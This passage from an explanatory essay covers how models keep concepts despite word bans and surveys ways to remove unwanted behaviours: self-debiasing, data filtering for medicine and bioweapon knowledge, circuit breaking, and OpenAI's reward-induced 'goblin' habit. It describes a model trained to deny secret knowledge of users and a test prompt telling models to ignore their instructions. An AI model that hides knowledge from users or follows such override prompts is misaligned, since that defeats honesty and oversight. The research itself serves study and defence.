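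Training also leaves traces in words related to the secret one. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's logits before and after training to find the tokens that training made more likely. For the "smile" model, these included "selfies", "photographers", "photographs" and "emojis", although the training had suppressed "smile" itself.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, extended the work to a less obvious secret. They trained a model to give advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it had any information about the user's gender. They mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations to avoid leaving artificially clear traces. In selected examples, features related to women were strongly active when the model issued its denial. Reading internal states helped another model guess the secrets, but the best methods in this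 study used only the trained model's text.

These models couldn't give good hints without the concept. A model that only has to avoid insults doesn't need the concept in this way, so its training might weaken it more. Gemma had also been trained on many uses of "smile" before the experiments began. The experiments therefore show that a model can keep a concept whose word it never writes, but not what it would learn from data that never contained the word.

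### Turning internal states into text

The logit lens gives single tokens, so it is poorly suited to an idea that takes a sentence to express. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that produces readable descriptions instead. According to a summary of the paper, the method trains two models together. One turns an internal state into text, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the better the description.

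The method could help find concepts that a word search misses, since a description might mention contempt for the user even when the output contains no rude word. In one test, AI agents had to diagnose what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents given the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

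However, the descriptions aren't always right. Even an accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains information about the internal state, not that the model uses this information to choose its words. The intervention test is therefore still necessary.

### Asking the model

Some knowledge of a concept is visible from outside. Schick and colleagues gave language models a text, asked whether it contained, say, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

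$$p(\text{threat} \mid \text{text}) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}.$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the estimate is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. The researchers call this self-diagnosis, although some models judged text that another model had written. For each of Perspective's six attributes, they tested the models on the 10,000 GPT-2 sentences with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT2-XL was right 72.7% of the time on average, and the largest T5 was right 87.3% of the time.

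T5 recognised most of the toxic sentences even though it had seen few of the swearwords in them. Google had trained it on C4, a dataset from which it had removed every page containing a listed word. T5 was about seven times as large as GPT2-XL, which may explain why it did better. The test was fairly easy, since it left out borderline sentences, and the correct answers came from Perspective. Leaving out the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" sharply lowered the accuracy of almost all the models.

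### Using the concept against itself

Schick and colleagues then used what the model had learned about threats and insults to make it write fewer of them. Their method, self-debiasing, runs the model twice at each step. One run uses the text $x$ as it is. The other puts a sentence in front of it announcing that the following text contains, for example, a threat, which makes threatening words more likely. For each word $w$, the program computes

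$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{description}, x).$$

If $\Delta(w)$ is negative, meaning the description has made the word more likely, the program multiplies the word's usual probability by $e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}$, but never by less than 0.01. It keeps the other words' probabilities as they are, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the effect. With several descriptions, the program uses the lowest $\Delta$ for each word.

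The table applies this to the earlier example, "You are an", with invented probabilities for the run that announces an insult.

| Next word | Usual | With description | After, $\lambda=10$ | After, $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| imbecile | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| oaf | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| expert | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| other harmless words | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
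| **Chance of an insult** | **0.70** | **0.92** | **0.51** | **0.02** |

No list is involved, so "oaf" becomes less likely along with the other insults. A ban on "idiot" would have made it more likely.

On the 1,225 difficult prompts, this worked much better against threats than the word ban did, which had left them at 15.4%.

| GPT2-XL | Threats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 16.2% | 17.5 |
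| $\lambda=10$ | 11.3% | 17.6 |
| $\lambda=50$ | 7.8% | 19.2 |
| $\lambda=100$ | 6.7% | 21.4 |

At the strongest setting, threats fell by more than half. Perplexity rose moderately, but people rated the text as slightly more fluent and coherent than before. They also found fewer threats, 3.7% instead of 7.0%, but they judged only 100 prompts, so that difference could be chance. Short keywords such as "violent" and "threat" worked less well than full descriptions, reducing threats only to 8.9% at the strongest setting.

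The formula has little effect when the text already makes a threat almost certain. If the next word of a threat has a probability of 0.99, the description can raise it by at most 0.01. Even with $\lambda=100$, the program multiplies the probability by at least $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and after rescaling it is still about 0.97. This may be why, at $\lambda=10$, GPT2-XL continued one abusive quotation with exactly the same death threat as before.

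The experiment comes close to an intervention test, because describing a meaning changed how often many different wordings appeared. But it changed the prompt and the probabilities, not a known internal state. Kumar and colleagues also found that the method mostly suppressed trigger words, which is a reason to doubt that it always acts on meaning.

### Correlates and causes

A feature can follow a concept closely but have little influence on what the model writes. Lee and colleagues attributed the effect of DPO to weaker activity in a few toxic neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation in four models by setting the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to its level after DPO and leaving everything else unchanged.

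| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | After DPO | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The toxic neurons accounted for only a small part of the effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, about half of which pushed towards toxicity and half away from it. This corrects the explanation of how DPO works but doesn't undermine the finding that the toxic vectors survive, since Yang and colleagues also found them almost unchanged. Subtracting the probe's direction reduced toxicity in all four models, so the intervention test supports a broad toxicity direction more strongly than it supports the individual neurons.

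The steering condition in the Taboo study shows the same problem for single words. Candussio and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks an internal state into a few features from a large collection. For each word on a card, they had Gemma read the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by that word, and chose the feature that responded most strongly to the word. While the model wrote its description, they pushed its internal state away from the average of these features. About 56% of the descriptions followed the rules, far fewer than when a program masked the forbidden tokens.

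Suppressing one feature per word doesn't reliably remove the word either. This may be partly due to the choice of features, because a feature that responds when the model reads a word isn't necessarily the one that leads it to write the word. A better choice might therefore have more effect. Averaging the features also weakens the suppression, since each of five unrelated features of equal size receives only a fifth of it.

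The steered descriptions still conveyed much of the target's meaning. When Gemma guessed the target from them, the beginning of the right word was among its ten most likely answers for 21.1% of the cards, compared with 11.3% for descriptions it wrote when instructed to avoid the forbidden words. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the model kept the associations it needed to describe the target. The frequent switches into other languages under steering would fit this explanation if the intervention weakened the Italian words more than the concepts behind them.

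## Removing the cause of a behaviour

Token bans, steering and direct preference optimisation all act on a model that has already learned the behaviour. Filtering the training data can prevent the model from learning it. Filtering has had only moderate success against toxic language, but in two experiments with technical subjects it kept a model from learning most of a field. One of those experiments used only a list of words to filter the data.

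### Choosing tokens by their meaning

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while leaving their knowledge of biology and other subjects intact. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show any dangerous ability.

The token-level filter used a classifier that estimates whether each token belongs to medicine from the text on both sides of it. "Virus" counts as medical on a page about infections but not on a page about computer security, a distinction a token ban can't make. The classifier is also meant to mark whole phrases, such as all three words of "insert the catheter", although "insert" and "the" are harmless almost everywhere else.

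Rathi and Radford tried two ways of handling the marked tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads them, but training ignores how well it predicts them. The model is never trained to predict "catheter" in a medical text, but it can still use "catheter" to predict the unmarked words that follow. Removal also replaces every marked token with a special placeholder, which keeps the model from reading the medical words but leaves gaps in the text. Masking avoids the gaps, but the model might still infer something about the medical words it reads, much as GPT-3.5 inferred which cities were behind meaningless labels. Neither variant trains the model against the marked tokens, unlike the influence penalty of Coalson and colleagues.

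Rathi and Radford filter tokens rather than whole documents because models can learn from short passages in documents about something else. They recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though its training data consisted of English pages, a few of which contained short French quotations. A document filter could have prevented this only by dropping every page with a French sentence on it.

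### Labelling the tokens

Training such a classifier requires text with the medical tokens marked. Large collections of such text didn't exist, so Rathi and Radford made one using a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One language model described what each of the autoencoder's features responds to, and another picked out the descriptions that concerned medicine. This left about 600 reliable features.

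1. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above their average).
2. A token next to a medical one also counted if at least one of the features responded to it at all. The program repeated this step until no more tokens qualified.
3. Rathi and Radford trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over the training data, since running Gemma over all of it would have cost too much.

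The finished classifier still disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by marking tokens on weaker evidence, which caught more medical text but also removed more harmless text. Larger models still learned much of the harmless knowledge from the remaining text.

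However, classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, rather than individual tokens, were only slightly worse at choosing tokens. This could help with insults, because people can tell whether a sentence is insulting more easily than they can tell which of its tokens make it so.

### What the models failed to learn

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally badly. For the largest model, the estimate was about a thirtieth of the computing used to train the filtered model with document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth with token removal. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

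The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the size, or by a factor of about 870 from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the compute would be smaller than any in this range. The gap between 30 and 7,000 is too large for this to change the comparison.

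The filter directly interferes with predicting medical text, so the researchers also gave the largest models medical exams. On questions from Indian entrance exams and the US licensing exam, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their scores in the humanities and in sciences unrelated to medicine didn't noticeably change, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, another language model rated the token-filtered models' answers 10 to 20 times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's (the paper gives both figures). One filtered model said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

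Document filtering also brought the exam scores close to chance, so its main disadvantage is the extra damage it does to other abilities. The researchers compared the two methods in models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. Token filtering always did less damage to biology for the same loss of medical ability.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

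A model trained with medical tokens removed could still learn to recognise medical questions, although filtering toxic pages had made models worse at recognising abuse. Rathi and Radford further trained the largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. The token-filtered model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

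Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained without medical tokens can easily recognise medical text because it only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, the filtered models could separate medical from other text but had trouble separating neurology from infectious diseases, since both were unfamiliar.

If this explanation is right, the advantage wouldn't extend to insults. Any model trained on English will have learned every word of "You are not clever", even from carefully filtered data. A token-level filter could mark the sentence if its classifier recognised the insult, but "not" and "clever" would still appear on millions of other pages. The model would lack only examples of combining them to hurt someone, and those are harder to filter out than the names of drugs and diseases.

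### A blocklist that worked

A filter can sometimes work without using context. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept models from learning knowledge related to biological weapons with a blocklist drawn from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject. They measured this knowledge with a public set of fairly harmless questions.

1. A language model extracted technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text.
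2. It then checked each term again for relevance to biological risks.
3. The researchers kept the terms that occurred mostly in these papers or at least fairly often compared with general biology papers. The papers on the subject had to account for 40% or more of a term's occurrences.

This left 6,178 terms, such as "memory B cells" and "antibody-dependent cellular cytotoxicity". The strict version of the filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In milder versions, a classifier reviewed the documents the list flagged and let some through.

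O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, replacing any text they removed so that every model trained on the same amount. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the prompt left out the options, and a program compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. Guessing would score 25% on both versions. They measured general ability as the average score on four common benchmarks.

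| Training data | Options shown | Options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier review in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist with classifier review in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the options were hidden, the blocklist alone reduced the score to the level of guessing, with almost no loss of general ability. When the options were shown, it removed only about two fifths of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from clues in the options that the researchers didn't manage to exclude. The unfiltered model wasn't very knowledgeable, so these results don't show how well the blocklist would work on a much stronger model.

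### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

In the same experiment, O'Brien and colleagues directly compared preventing a model from learning something with suppressing it afterwards. They applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which means training a finished model so that text on a chosen subject scrambles its internal states. Before any further training, this worked about as well as filtering.

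The researchers then trained both kinds of model a little further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The treated model quickly recovered its knowledge of the subject, even though the articles were unrelated to it. The filtered models didn't improve, presumably because they had no knowledge to recover. Even 10,000 steps of further training on relevant scientific papers (305 million tokens) had much less effect on them than on the treated model. The researchers report that filtering outperformed earlier safeguards by more than a factor of ten.

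This resembles what Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2, where amplifying the triggers of seven vectors brought back the toxicity that preference training had suppressed. Rathi and Radford report a similar difference for medicine. They compared a model whose training data had medical tokens removed with one that had gone through unlearning, which also disrupts a finished model's internal states. The first needed 13 times as much further training on medical text as the second to catch up with an unfiltered model. For document filtering, the factor was only 1.5.

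Suppression had one advantage over filtering, in that it usually worked even when the prompt contained the answer. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage with the answer in it, the filtered models answered well, while the models with circuit breaking mostly failed. Filtering had removed the facts but left the general ability to read a passage and answer questions about it. So filtering may offer little protection when the facts are publicly available and the model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with circuit breaking.

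### Words as an index

Filtering out documents that contained listed technical terms brought a model close to guessing, while Shutterstock's list of rude words left most of the toxicity in place. A plausible reason is that a laboratory method is hard to explain in detail without its specialised vocabulary, so a list of technical terms finds nearly all the documents that teach it. The filter removes each document whole, including the sentences in plain English, so the model never learns the subject and can't describe it in other words. Insults don't need any particular vocabulary, so a list of rude words finds only some of the documents from which a model can learn them.

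The argument also depends on how many documents teach the same thing. Suppose $n$ documents state a fact, and the filter catches each one with probability $r$, independently of the others. The chance that no document with the fact survives is

$$r^n.$$

In a test on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' list caught 98% of the relevant ones. With $r=0.98$, a fact that appears in 10 documents has an 82% chance of disappearing completely, while one that appears in 100 has only a 13% chance. If the list caught only half of the documents, even the rarer fact would almost certainly survive. So a list has to be nearly complete, and it works best for facts that few documents mention. Insults meet neither condition, because many toxic pages remained in C4 after the word filter, and a model can learn to be rude from almost any of them.

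An index can still work even if many of its entries are wrong. At its ordinary setting, the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues confirmed only about one in nine of the documents that the list had flagged in the main stage. They also removed a news report about oil prices during the pandemic. The amount of text removed doesn't explain the success either. Shutterstock's list removed 21% of an unfiltered version of C4, but its effect on toxicity was moderate.

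Other evidence suggests that word lists failed against toxicity only partly because they miss too many pages. If that were the whole explanation, a classifier that doesn't need listed words should do much better. The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried did work better than a word list, but it was still far less effective than filtering was for biology. Classifiers also miss implicit hostility, so some of the text that teaches toxicity will have remained in the training data.

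O'Brien and colleagues favour a different account. They distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, from propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. They tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder than an unfiltered model to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to lead into harmful behaviour with examples in the prompt. The result fits their account, although the model was small and complying with a request differs from insulting someone.

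The two explanations are compatible, because a propensity that needs no precise knowledge will usually have no special vocabulary. But training data do affect propensities, as Coalson and colleagues show. The contrast between biology and toxicity is also partly due to the tests, since an exam averages over answers while the usual toxicity score takes the worst of 25 continuations.

Even in technical fields, an index to documents is incomplete. The gap between a factor of 30 and a factor of 7,000 in the medicine experiment suggests that much medical knowledge is scattered over pages about other things. The 98% figure may also be too favourable. Many of the test documents were papers like those the list came from, and the ordinary web pages were all ones the list had already flagged, so the test couldn't count any web pages the list missed.

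The explanation that the word acts as an index is therefore inferred from several experiments that differ in many ways. A direct test, which nobody seems to have done, would be to rewrite the technical documents without any of the listed terms, put them back into the training data and see whether the knowledge returns.

### Goblins

The cause of a behaviour can also be a reward. Many models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In 2026 OpenAI traced an odd habit of its models to one of these scores.

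According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company looked into its models' verbal tics after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. It found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model used the words in metaphors, such as calling a small problem a little goblin. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

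One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to avoid taking serious subjects too seriously. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

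A simple formula shows why such a reward affects more than one word. In a common form of reinforcement learning, which also discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point, the ideal result of training is to change the probability $p(x)$ of an answer $x$ to

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward, $\beta$ determines how far the model may move, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose any metaphor with a creature earns one extra point and $\beta$ is 0.5. Every such answer then becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to an equally good answer without a creature, whether it mentions a goblin, a gremlin or a raccoon. Banning "goblin" would leave the increase for the others in place. OpenAI's account doesn't say which form of training it used, but it did find other creatures. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics,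 while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although only answers given with them earned the reward. This isn't very surprising, because the model uses the same parameters in both cases. According to OpenAI, the habit can also spread through training data. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples in later training, so the next model can learn a tic that a reward made common, without being rewarded for it. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

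### Telling the model not to mention them

OpenAI found the cause only after it had begun training GPT-5.5. Employees who tried the model in Codex, the company's coding agent, immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction against them. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction was in a file OpenAI had published with the program. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the instruction lists six creatures and also rules out "other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

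The instruction is wider than a token ban, because it names a category and allows for exceptions. A user whose program is about pigeons can still get an answer about pigeons. But the instruction does not change the model's parameters, so the habit remains wherever it is missing. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature words. The website Arena, where people compare models, uses no such instruction, and its operators reported seeing the creature words in GPT-5.5's answers there.

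The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes a small test of the Codex instructions, with ten answers per question and model. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times without the instructions and never with them. GPT-5.4 chose it three times without them and never with them. GPT-5.5 never chose it with or without them, and open questions about fantasy produced almost no mentions of goblins from any model. The habit evidently depended on the kind of conversation, so a few simple questions could easily miss it.

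Naming the creatures in an instruction may also have side effects. In the same test, when told to ignore its instructions and name a creature beginning with "g", GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" three times out of ten with the Codex instructions and never without them. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 always answered "good" with the instructions and "bad" without them. The line about creatures may not have caused either result, because the Codex instructions cover much more than goblins and GPT-5.4's three "goblin" answers could be chance.

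### Removing the reward

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4's answers fell. Withdrawing it removed the situation in which the habit was most common, but not what the models had learned. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality as an option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. It reports the two steps together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Either step alone would probably have been incomplete, because the old examples would still have taught the habit, or the old reward would have favoured creatures again as soon as the model happened to mention one.

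Words can also identify which training examples to filter out. A metaphor about a creature has to name the creature, so a list of creature words should find most of the examples that teach this habit. It would miss other playful metaphors, such as one about a haunted printer. If the reward had favoured playfulness in general, removing the creatures would only have changed the form the playfulness took, but OpenAI's comparison suggests that the reward favoured the creatures themselves.

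It is hard to say whether the repair worked, because there seems to be no published count of creature words in the models after GPT-5.5. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026, when OpenAI's newest models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found few comparable measurements for recent releases from any developer. OpenAI published a note in September about stock terms and awkward phrasing in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but it gives selected side-by-side examples, which can't show how often a habit still occurs.
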